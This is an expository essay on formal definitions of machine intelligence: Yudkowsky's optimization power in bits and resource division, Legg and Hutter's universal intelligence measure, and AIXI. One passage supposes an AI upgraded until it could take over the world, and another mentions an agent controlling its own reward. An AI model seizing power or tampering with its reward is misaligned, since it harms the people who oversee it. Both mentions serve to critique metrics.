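# Measuring intelligence as optimization across many environments, with resources counted

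## What these definitions try to measure

One family of definitions in artificial intelligence research treats a system as intelligent to the degree that it can bring about outcomes that rank high by some standard. The best known comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who reviewed a century of psychologists' definitions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and condensed them into one sentence, which treats intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Because the sentence doesn't mention brains, language or consciousness, it can apply to a dog, a person or a chess program.

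Legg also compiled 71 definitions, 53 of them from dictionaries and psychologists. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that these 53 were black boxes with human parts inside. He preferred the AI researchers' definitions, which were about goals and search, and some of which also mentioned scarcity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, to reach goals.

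AI researchers wanted definitions of this kind because the obvious alternative, the IQ test, suits machines badly. An IQ score gives a person's position within a human group. The original quotient divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern tests place each person on a bell curve with a mean of 100. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale for machines because, as they pointed out, some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the spread of machine performance shifts with every advance in technology.

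A machine's score on a human intelligence test may not mean what a person's score means. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving machines such tests to strapping a heart-rate monitor onto a robot arm: the monitor may show a number, but a zero wouldn't mean the robot had died. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, so scores can be compared between two populations only if test-takers with the same amount of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever population they come from. Researchers have to check that this holds for language models before treating their scores as measures of a human trait. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that training data may contain the test's own questions, and that engineers have already built systems specifically to solve IQ puzzles. A machine's score still shows how well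 it does on those problems, but it is weak evidence of general ability.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter explain their vocabulary with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, a player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, and then the game repeats.

The player is the *agent*, meaning anything that receives observations and chooses actions. The coins and whoever tosses them and pays out make up the *environment*, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The observation is how the coins landed, and the *reward* is a number, either one dollar or zero. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing guesses, and its *goal* is to collect as much reward as it can.

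With fair coins, one head comes up in half of all rounds, no heads in a quarter, and two heads in a quarter. The policy "always guess one" therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, against 33 cents for guessing at random. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and "always guess one" earns only 18 cents. Guessing two becomes the best policy once each coin's chance of heads passes two thirds. An agent that keeps a tally of results will notice the bias and change its guess. The best policy depends on the environment, so an agent that does not know its environment in advance has to learn.

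Expressing a goal as a reward makes it possible to test agents that don't understand language. Experimenters can't tell a rat what an experiment requires, so they reward the right behaviour with food and let the rat work it out. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to cover machines without language too, so they put the goal into the environment. If a chessboard replaces the coins and only checkmate earns a reward, the same agent has a new goal.

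### Counting success in bits

Dollars won at coin-guessing and games won at chess have no common unit. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed one. The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way of counting those outcomes. Take the outcome that actually came about, count all the outcomes at least as good, and see what fraction of the total they make up. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target the process has hit. Because real targets are minute, Yudkowsky puts the result on a logarithmic scale:

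*optimization power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)*

Landing in the best 1 in 1,024 of possible outcomes counts as 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that qualify, so 20 bits means landing in about the best one in a million.

Ten rounds of the coin game, for instance, have 1,024 possible sequences of wins and losses. A player who prefers more wins to fewer and wins all ten has reached the single best sequence, which is worth 10 bits. Nine wins are worth about 6.5 bits, because eleven sequences are at least that good. A physical object has far too many possible arrangements to count. Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* (2008) is a Toyota Corolla, made of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms would run at all, let alone as well as a Corolla, so the car embodies a great deal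 of optimization even though better cars are possible.

Counting outcomes equally assumes that they would be equally likely without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with an explicit default probability, which is the chance of a result this good if the agent had done nothing or had taken some standard action. The choice of baseline can change the score substantially. If the default player always guesses one head on fair coins, ten straight wins have a probability of 1 in 1,024 and count as 10 bits. If the default player guesses at random, with a one-in-three chance each round, the probability falls to 1 in 59,049 and the same wins count as nearly 16 bits. A score in bits therefore means little without a stated baseline, and one reader argued in the discussion of that essay that finding the right baseline is nearly the whole problem.

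A ranking also discards how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes scores the same whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries using numerical values instead of ranks, but finds that adding one very bad outcome with no chance of happening can make the score arbitrarily low. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate his measure exactly for most real problems, and offers it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

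### Program length and simplicity

The measure takes the preference ordering as given, so after any thirty coin flips, someone could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers this objection by considering the length of a description of the world. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is makes the description longer, so the statement is worth including only if it shortens the rest of the description by more than it adds.

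The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, which gives computer science an exact notion of the shortest description. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with two strings of digits. The first consists of a trillion 0s, and its complexity is low because a tiny program can print it by looping a trillion times. The second begins 111010110000010 and continues just as irregularly, so it probably has no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it. Most strings are like this because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself.

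Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition has to fix a *reference machine*, the universal computer on which the programs run. Any universal computer can imitate any other by using a translating program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to a string's complexity, and this limit is the same for every string. A translator of a few thousand bits is negligible for a trillion random digits, but it could account for most of the measured complexity of a string of fifteen digits.

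A harder limitation is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program that outputs a string proves that the string's complexity is at most that program's length. But ruling out a shorter one requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and some of them keep running with no sign of whether they will ever stop. Researchers can therefore only approximate it.

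A program can also describe an environment. The coin game takes only a few lines of code, while a simulation of a city's traffic takes many more. Adding up an agent's success over infinitely many environments requires weighting them unequally, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, those with shorter programs.

### Strength, breadth and cost

Greater intelligence may involve more than additional bits of optimization, and chess programs are the standard reason for thinking so. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which took enormous optimization power over chess positions, but it could do nothing else. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Deep Blue also couldn't play the coin game, which a dozen-line program could play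 well by keeping a tally.

Chen adds the Go program AlphaGo to the example and asks whether an agent that excels at one problem is more intelligent than one that does well at many. We can't answer that with a chess score, however many bits it is. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) takes the more radical view that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and that it can't be reduced to a single quantity without arbitrary choices. If that is right, every overall intelligence score depends on someone's choice of weights.

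Natural selection has solved a wide range of problems, producing wings, venoms and immune systems, but it took an enormous amount of time and a vast number of organisms to do so. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact* (2024) estimates that the last common ancestor of all present life lived about 4.2 billion years ago. *The geologic history of primary productivity* (Crockford and colleagues, 2023) estimates that between 10³⁹ and 10⁴⁰ cells have lived on Earth.

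Those trials achieved vastly more than blind guesses would have, because selection keeps small improvements and builds on them. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) also measures selection's work in bits. Each letter of DNA has four possible values, so fixing one letter is worth 2 bits. 10⁴⁰ random guesses could be expected to hit a target of about 133 bits, or some 66 letters of DNA, whereas the common ancestor already had genes for around 2,600 proteins.

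Evolution is slow compared with a programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky considers a mutation whose bearers have 3% more children than others. It has only about a 6% chance of spreading, and if it does spread, it takes an average of 768 generations to reach every member of a population of 100,000.

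Selection can't work without differences in how many offspring individuals leave. Hledík and colleagues proved that there is a limit to how many bits it can gain in a generation. The limit rises with the size of the population and with those differences, and it is higher than earlier theorists had thought. Hledík and colleagues also found that selection can need much less variation in fitness per bit when it is weak. In a population of *N*, very weak selection on a gene can gain up to *N* bits for each unit of variation in fitness, while the strongest possible selection gains one.

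A score in bits leaves out the resources a system uses. One reader of *Optimization* objected in 2008 that if time, trials and resources aren't counted, the "best" method is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best result. Yudkowsky's essay had already suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes natural selection as its model and counts failed attempts before the first success, with fewer failures meaning more intelligence. This measure omits other resources, so two systems that each fail ten times score the same even if one uses a thousand times as much computation on every attempt.

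These cases call for three separate quantities. *Strength* is how good an outcome a system can reach on a given task. *Breadth*, or generality, is how evenly it succeeds across tasks of different kinds. *Resource use* is how much time, computation and energy it uses, and how many failed attempts it makes. A system's *raw capability* is what it can achieve regardless of the resources it uses, and its *efficiency* is what it achieves relative to those resources. Deep Blue had strength without breadth. Natural selection has both, but it uses far more resources than any engineer could supply. The tally-keeping program uses few resources and is moderately adaptable, but it is too weak for any game much harder than coin-guessing. Legg and Hutter's measure combines strength with breadth and does not count computation. Yudkowsky's phrase for intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", also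 includes resource use.

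## Dividing optimization power by resources

Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, its processing power and the bandwidth of its senses. It reminded him of a complaint by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought that programmers spend lines of code, so people who count those lines as output are entering them on the wrong side of the ledger. Yudkowsky took the same view of memory and processing power, hence the division he proposed in *Optimization*:

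*intelligence = optimization power in bits ÷ resources used*

A reader on LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts these essays, has since argued that the researcher had a point, because AI systems have grown more capable by using more computation. Both views can be right, since processing power may predict what a system can do without showing how well the system uses it.

Yudkowsky proposed dividing by resources mainly so that natural selection would not look as intelligent as human engineers. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he thought that engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would far surpass biology.

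*Optimization* also words the measure without division, as the amount of prior optimization a system needed to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. Blind search needs almost no design, so it scores low. A program that finds an equally good answer in a thousandth of the time takes more design, perhaps by a skilled programmer, so it scores higher. This score could also be expressed in bits, based on the fraction of all possible programs that would do at least as well with the same resources. That would require choosing a way to count programs, which is at least as awkward as counting outcomes.

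Yudkowsky set out eight criteria for a good definition, and they explain the numerator of his formula better than the denominator. A definition should separate what intelligence does from what it looks like. The Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human in conversation, doesn't do this. Similarly, anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, but knowing this doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. The definition should also supply a quantity, as lift does for aircraft, and it shouldn't be tailored to humans. A "Fly-Q" test standardized on the average pigeon wouldn't have helped the Wright brothers. Cheating should count as well, since taking the opponent's queen off the board in chess is creative outside a tournament. The scale should give a high score to something that could surround a star with solar collectors, and a low one to something that couldn't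 build a wooden wagon.

The definition should also allow comparisons between systems with different goals. Average utility can't do this, because adding 3 to all of a system's utilities, or multiplying them by 5, changes the average but not the system's preferences. Bits avoid this problem because they depend only on how the system ranks outcomes. Yudkowsky also wanted observers to be able to recognize intelligence without assuming what the system's goals are. He would have liked a practical test too, but gave it up because it conflicted with allowing for cheats and differing goals. None of the eight criteria mentions resources.

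The formula nevertheless became the working definition of intelligence at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization that Yudkowsky co-founded. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, started with Legg and Hutter's definition and imagined two agents that are about equally good at getting what they want, though one needs far more resources. The one that needs fewer seems to optimize more intelligently, so Muehlhauser divided optimization power by resources.

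He admitted the result was vague, and defended working with vague terms by pointing to self-driving cars. Engineers made decades of progress on them without settling whether a car that follows a buried cable counts as self-driving. In a footnote he sketched a more precise version, with a standard set of preferences and environments and a penalty for resource use. The weights on those preferences and environments would reflect human concerns, so science would count for more than abstract art, and success in the solar system for more than success inside a black hole.

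### The giant lookup table

Muehlhauser liked definitions based on performance observable from outside. The philosopher Ned Block had attacked such definitions in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that two people could have by typing for an hour, and store them all in a machine. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. It could converse for the full hour as well as a person, just by looking up its replies. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence on display belonged to the programmers. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

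A table can reproduce any agent's behaviour exactly if it lists every history of observations the agent could receive and what the agent would do after each. The table then has the same optimization power as the agent. On LessWrong, where people call this a giant lookup table, one reader argued that the ordinary concept of intelligence already includes some notion of efficiency, because we hesitate to call the table intelligent even though it can solve every problem the agent can. The table needs an enormous amount of storage, so dividing its optimization power by storage reduces its score to almost nothing.

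Another reader objected that no such table could exist. If an agent sees through a one-megapixel camera with 256 shades of grey, its first frame could be any of 256^1,000,000 images. That number has about 2.4 million digits, while the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ particles. A table that fitted on real hardware would have to omit almost every case, so it would do badly at most tasks, and its optimization power would be low even before dividing by resources. The same reader would call a table extremely intelligent if it could cure cancer, prove astonishing theorems and write a prize-winning romance.

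Block had anticipated the complaint about size. He was asking what the concept of intelligence requires, so the machine only had to be conceivable. A similar defence of the LessWrong argument holds that a universe with vastly more computing power than ours could hold the table, and that people who learned how it worked might still decline to call it intelligent and instead credit whatever process had filled it in.

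This defence works for Block, but it is less helpful for dividing by resources. In a universe with unlimited storage, the table's size wouldn't count against it, yet it would still only be looking things up. Small tables raise the same difficulty in our own universe. Noughts and crosses has 5,478 reachable positions, so a table with the best move for each fits in a few kilobytes and plays perfectly without any search. It achieves a lot with few resources. The reason to deny that it is intelligent is its lack of breadth, since it can't play anything else.

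### Hanson's production function

The economist Robin Hanson commented on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* that it was unclear what distinguished intelligence from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. A later reader gave the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can then bring about far more than Einstein could, but is no cleverer than before. Dividing by resources seems to deal with this problem, at least if the bank balance counts as a resource alongside the brain.

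Hanson thought that simply dividing optimization power by resources made little sense. He proposed using a *production function*, which gives a system's output on a task for every combination of inputs. A farm's production function gives the harvest for each amount of land, labour and fertilizer, and its slope shows how much another tonne of fertilizer would add. Harvest per tonne of fertilizer describes only one point on that curve, and it changes with how much the farmer spreads. Hanson acknowledged that it is difficult to group very different tasks and inputs into a manageable number of categories, and then to decide which of a system's features count as its intelligence.

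Blind search has a simple production function. Suppose a searcher draws *n* outcomes at random and keeps the best one. On average, about one outcome in *n* will be at least as good as the one kept, so the searcher achieves about log₂(*n*) bits of optimization. It gets 10 bits from 1,024 tries and 20 bits from 1,048,576, so the bits per try fall by a factor of 512 even though the method is the same.

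Now compare a steady searcher that learns a little from each attempt and gains a tenth of a bit every time.

| Searcher | Tries | Bits | Bits per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Blind | 1,024 | 10 | 0.0098 |
| Blind | 1,048,576 | 20 | 0.000019 |
| Steady | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

Blind search would need about 10³⁰ tries to match what the steady searcher achieves in 1,000. Yet a blind searcher who stops after four tries gets five times as many bits per try as the steady one. Searches that stop early score higher on this ratio because it divides a logarithmic measure, bits, by a plain count of tries.

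Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was "a very naive method" and gave a counterexample. One mind gets 40 bits of optimization from a trillion operations, and another, with the same goals in the same domain, gets 80 bits from two trillion. Their ratios are identical, but he thought the 80-bit mind was probably better designed. A comparison with blind search supports his view. If each guess took one operation, blind search would also get about 40 bits from a trillion operations, but doubling the number of operations would add only one bit. To reach 80 bits, it would need roughly 600 billion times as many operations as the 80-bit mind used. Yudkowsky's alternative wording handles this case better, since programs that can reach 80 bits with two trillion operations are presumably much rarer than programs that can reach 40 bits with one trillion.

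He was less convinced that production functions solved the problem. The slope of a production function is also a ratio, extra output divided by extra resources, and he asked whether that was much less naive. Economists also work mostly with interchangeable units, such as tonnes of steel, whereas a mind mostly produces information, and a second copy of a file adds almost nothing to the first. If someone draws on a thousand memories to write one essay, it isn't obvious how much they have used or produced. Market prices would put everything into one currency, but the prices would have to be right.

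Suppose an outside observer sees that a mind would rather have two units of processing than one of memory. Memory may be worth less than twice as much as processing, or the mind may be using its memory poorly. The observer can't tell which without already knowing how good the mind is.

Yudkowsky ended by calling the division "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources. He had in mind an ordering that ranks one system above another if it performs better with the same resources. He accepted that this might give only a *partial ordering*, in which some pairs of systems can't be ranked against each other.

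Yudkowsky's own two minds may be such a pair. As one reader pointed out, we don't know what either would achieve with the other's resources. Given only a trillion operations, the 80-bit mind might manage 79 bits, or it might not work at all. Even blind and steady search have no overall ranking, because blind search is ahead on budgets of 2 to 58 tries and steady search is ahead from 59 onwards. A partial ordering still ranks engineers above evolution, the comparison Yudkowsky cared about most, if he was right that engineers would outdo evolution given the same time and experiments.

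### Rare solutions that are easy to find

The numerator also has a problem, which the philosopher Toby Ord raised in the comments on both essays. One program might have to output ten million bits with no two neighbouring bits different, and another ten million bits that form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. Only two strings meet the first requirement, all ones and all zeros, so a program that outputs either scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings are pleasant songs, so a program that composes one scores lower, even though composing a song takes far more work than printing ten million ones, which needs only a few lines of code. Dividing by resources increases the simpler program's lead, because that program also uses fewer resources.

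Yudkowsky replied that printing ones looks trivial only because a person sees the short program immediately and doesn't notice the work of inventing it. (He called it the alternating-bits problem, which also has two solutions.) A solver that tried random strings and learned only whether each was right or wrong would take longer to find one of the two uniform strings than to find a song. He also asked Ord to imagine a mind that composes easily but struggles over every bit of the uniform string.

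He therefore kept bits as the basic measure and treated impressiveness to humans as something more complicated, to be built on top of it. This would partly involve asking how early a program that solves the problem appears in a list of all possible programs. The program that prints ones would appear very early.

The reply depends heavily on the solver learning nothing from its failures. Another commenter noted that if each attempt received a graded score, the solver could improve the uniform string step by step, and the song would again be the much harder task. A reader of *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong post from 2012, made a similar point with arithmetic and logic. Finding the one 300-bit number that completes an addition counts as 300 bits of optimization, and so does finding the one combination of 300 true-or-false values that satisfies a logical formula. Subtraction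 finds the missing number quickly, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula. The bit counts are the same because they depend only on how rare the solutions are, while the difficulty of finding a solution also depends on the clues available during the search.

Ord also asked Yudkowsky for an example that measured intelligence over a set of problems, since the definition was supposed to cover many domains. Yudkowsky agreed that talking about optimization is more natural when a system performs well on several problems. With only one problem, describing the system's goal may take as many words as describing its output, in which case the goal explains nothing. But he didn't give an example of how to calculate a score across domains, and Ord found the proposal no more precise than Legg and Hutter's.

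### More power and a lower score

Suppose the owner of a moderately powerful AI can double its optimization power by tripling its resources. A LessWrong reader pointed out that, by the formula, this upgrade makes the AI less intelligent, because its score falls to two thirds of what it was. After ten such upgrades, its power has grown 1,024-fold and its score is below 2% of the original. An AI could therefore become able to take over the world while its measured intelligence sank towards zero. Another reader replied that the low score would not make it any less dangerous.

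One defense of the formula was that any sensible agent should at least triple its power when its resources triple, since it could run three copies of itself. Bits add up across independent problems, so three copies working on separate problems get three times as many bits in total, but three blind searchers working on the same problem gain only log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits, over one. The objector answered that machine learning algorithms typically give diminishing returns to extra resources, and that in many cases mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do better. If intelligence is power divided by resources, AI systems that improved by acquiring more hardware would then undergo an "intelligence implosion".

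The same reader asked whether a mouse is more intelligent than an ant. A mouse has much more optimization power, but it also has a much larger brain, so the ant might come out ahead after dividing by resources. This is quite likely because optimization power is measured on a logarithmic scale. If the mouse's brain used 300 times the resources of the ant's and the ant achieved 20 bits, the mouse would need 6,000 bits to match it, which means hitting a target of one in 2⁶⁰⁰⁰. The reader's point was that a definition which leaves the matter open is far from what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, whether or not the ant would win. Someone else compared an AI on a supercomputer that thinks at a third-grade level with one on a phone that thinks at a second-grade level and uses a thousandth of the resources. Most people would call the supercomputer's AI more intelligent.

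A better defence of the formula is that it should count only the resources a task requires. Someone who can solve a problem for five dollars can still do so after receiving a million, so the extra money doesn't lower their score. This defence works for problems with a definite finish, but not for open-ended goals, where a system can always use more resources to get a slightly better result, as the upgraded AI did.

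Other readers doubted that the formula needed a denominator. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, one argued that bits already reflect resources, because they measure the outcome a system achieves. An AI that will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something scores zero if it spends the year on an exhaustive search that doesn't finish. A critic replied that exhaustive search would get one score after ten minutes and another after ten years, so someone still has to specify the time allowed. The defender accepted this, and said that the score belongs to a whole system, including its code, hardware and power supply, rather than to an algorithm alone.

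## Adding up success over all computable environments

Yudkowsky never gave Ord a way to calculate one score across many domains, but Legg and Hutter had published a formula for it the year before. They translated each part of their one-sentence definition of intelligence into mathematics. The formula gives any agent a single score, called its *universal intelligence*.

### Success in one environment

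The environment and the agent take turns, possibly forever. Each turn of the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. Legg and Hutter represent the agent as a rule, π (pi), that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. They represent the environment as a rule, μ (mu), that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history. In the coin game with fair coins, μ gives the guess "one head" a 50% chance of winning, whatever happened in earlier rounds.

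Which of two agents has earned more reward can depend on how many rounds we count. Suppose a hasty agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while an explorer averages 0.2 for the first 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the hasty agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at about round 640 and leads after that. To say which agent is better, we have to decide how much later rewards count.

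Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents through rewards, usually decide this with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten rounds away and about 0.004 a hundred rounds away. An agent that discounts at this rate hardly plans beyond 20 rounds. No single horizon suits every task, since looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter also wanted one measure of intelligence, but each choice of discount factor would have given them a different one.

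They got rid of the discount factor by restricting the environments instead. An environment qualifies only if the total reward it pays can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. Each environment then has its own timetable: one might pay out nearly everything in the first ten rounds, and another might pay nothing until the thousandth. The agent's success is the total it can expect to collect:

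*V(π, μ) = expected value of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)*

Here r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. The agent and the environment may both behave partly at random, so V is an expected value, meaning an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. V always lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, addressed the objection that the cap is unrealistic because nothing in nature stops an animal's rewards from adding up. They answered that the universe doesn't contain rewards for particular agents. Something has to interpret the state of the world as good or bad, as pain does when a person touches a hot stove, and the cap applies to that interpretation. The most accurate model would have a separate goal system alongside the agent and the environment, but they put it inside the environment for simplicity.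 They couldn't put it inside the agent, because an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compared to a person taking drugs.

### Which environments count

A "wide range of environments" should be as wide as possible, but Legg and Hutter couldn't include every conceivable rule μ. There are more rules than finite descriptions, so most rules have no finite description, and no computer could run a test in them. Most would also have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore used the set E of all environments that obey the reward cap and whose probabilities a program can compute. These environments can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can compute the probability of heads on each flip of a fair coin, even though no program can predict how the flips will land.

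Some critics objected to this assumption because the physical world might not be computable. Legg and Hutter replied that no known law of physics is uncomputable. Even a quantum computer can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't compute with enough time. If physicists discovered an uncomputable process, it might be possible to base the measure on a broader model of computation. Even without that change, an agent that copes with computable environments would probably do well in our universe, because they approximate it so closely.

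E has infinitely many members, because programs can be of any length, so a plain average doesn't work and some environments have to count for more than others. If every environment had a weight of one millionth, a million of them would use up all the weight. The same problem arises with any equal weight above zero, and a weight of exactly zero would give every agent a score of zero. Averaging over the first *n* environments on a list and letting *n* grow doesn't help either, because the answer can depend on the order of the list.

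### Weighting by simplicity

Legg and Hutter chose the weights by considering what an agent should believe when it doesn't know which environment it is in. Several explanations usually fit what the agent has seen so far, and Legg and Hutter thought it should favour the simplest, a principle known as *Occam's razor*. IQ tests also reward this preference. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58. The answer 10 counts as correct because "add two each time" is a much simpler rule.

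A sensible choice can still turn out badly. In one of their examples, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Every "yes" wins the note and every "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying yes, but in this game a thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that rewards good reasoning on average, even though it will sometimes fail, so they gave simple environments more weight than complex ones. (Simple here means having a short program, which isn't the same as being easy to do well in.)

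The weight of an environment is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. If you wrote a program by flipping a coin for every bit, you would have a one in 8 chance of producing a particular 3-bit program and a one in 1,024 chance of producing a particular 10-bit program. Legg and Hutter use a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, so a series of flips can produce only one program. The weights therefore add up to no more than 1, even though there are infinitely many environments.

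Multiplying an agent's success in each environment by that environment's weight, and adding up the results, gives the full measure:

*Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E*

Υ is the Greek capital upsilon, and Σ means "add up". The goal doesn't need its own symbol, because each environment determines what earns reward.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor to justify the weights. Mathematically, the weights only need to have a finite sum, and dividing by four for every extra bit would meet that requirement as well as dividing by two. The choice of weights therefore depends on the argument for simplicity and on the reference machine that runs the programs.

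The unequal weights do answer one objection, which is based on the *No Free Lunch* theorems. These show that if every possible problem counts equally, all search methods do equally well on average, since whatever a method gains on some problems it loses on others. The computer scientist Bruce Edmonds argued that this makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems don't apply, because their measure doesn't count all environments equally. They admitted that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, but knew of none.

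A world with only three environments shows how the weights work:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's success | Generalist's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 bits | 0.001 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total score** | | | **0.001** | **0.078** |

The specialist is perfect in C and useless elsewhere, while the generalist is mediocre in A and B and useless in C. The generalist scores 80 times as much. Raising its result in A from 0.50 to 0.51 would add more to its score than becoming perfect in C. Even an agent perfect in all three environments would score only about 0.157, so a score means little unless we know the maximum.

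### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter tested the formula on imaginary agents to see whether it ranked them sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks last, unless another agent is trying to fail. The random agent still scores above zero, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does.

Deep Blue also scores very low. It would do extremely well in the chess environment, but if the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add only about 10⁻³⁰¹ to its total. Legg and Hutter were happy with this result. They told the journalist Cyril Fievet that it agreed with their view of intelligence as a strong ability to adapt (*Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, 2005).

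A simple table learner scores higher than either. It records which rewards followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record for its current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. This method is crude, but it picks up basic patterns in a great many environments, including very simple patterns that Deep Blue would miss.

The table learner fails when the right action depends on what it did before. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe, which rewards the agent only when it switches from one action to the other. The best policy is to alternate, but the table learner has no record of its previous action. A learner whose table covers the last two rounds can discover that switching is rewarded, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher. But a table of ten combinations grows to a hundred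 when it has to cover pairs of them, and the agent needs more rounds to fill it. In an environment that gives most of its reward early, the simpler learner could do better.

Both learners choose the action they expect to earn the most reward in the next round, so they do poorly in a playground. An agent at the bottom of a slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for nothing and earn sixteen times as much by sliding down in the next round. All the rewards halve every round to keep the total below the cap. An agent that always rests collects 1/32 + 1/64 + …, or 1/16 in total. An agent that alternates between climbing and sliding collects 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 1/3, more than five times as much. A planner that adds up the expected rewards of the next two rounds will climb, so it ranks above both table learners.

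These comparisons are informal, and Legg and Hutter say it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher. They don't know how humans would rank. People should manage very simple environments well, but much of the human brain is specialized for information from the senses, so Legg and Hutter suggest that a person might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

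*AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, gets the highest score. It considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and gives shorter programs more weight, as the measure does. It then works out the outcome of every possible course of action under each program, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward.

Suppose just two programs still fit the evidence, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. One action would lead to a total reward of 0.5 if the shorter program is right and 0 if the longer one is. Another would lead to 0.3 if the shorter is right and 0.9 if the longer is. The first is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the second is worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42, so AIXI takes the second, even though the first is better if the shorter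 program is right. AIXI tries something unfamiliar when what it might learn is worth more than the reward it gives up, so it doesn't need a separate rule for exploring.

AIXI ranks first because Legg and Hutter derived their formula from a ranking that uses AIXI's own weights. That ranking, from Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), places one agent at least as high as another if its expected reward under those weights is at least as great after every possible history. AIXI's first place is therefore no evidence that the formula measures intelligence. Better evidence is that the formula follows from a mainstream informal definition and puts the simple agents in a believable order.

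AIXI is also best only on average. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that it doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment. Hutter gives an example that shows why no agent could. He describes two environments that an agent can't tell apart before it acts. In each, the first action leads either to heaven (full reward forever) or to hell (no reward forever), and the action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other.

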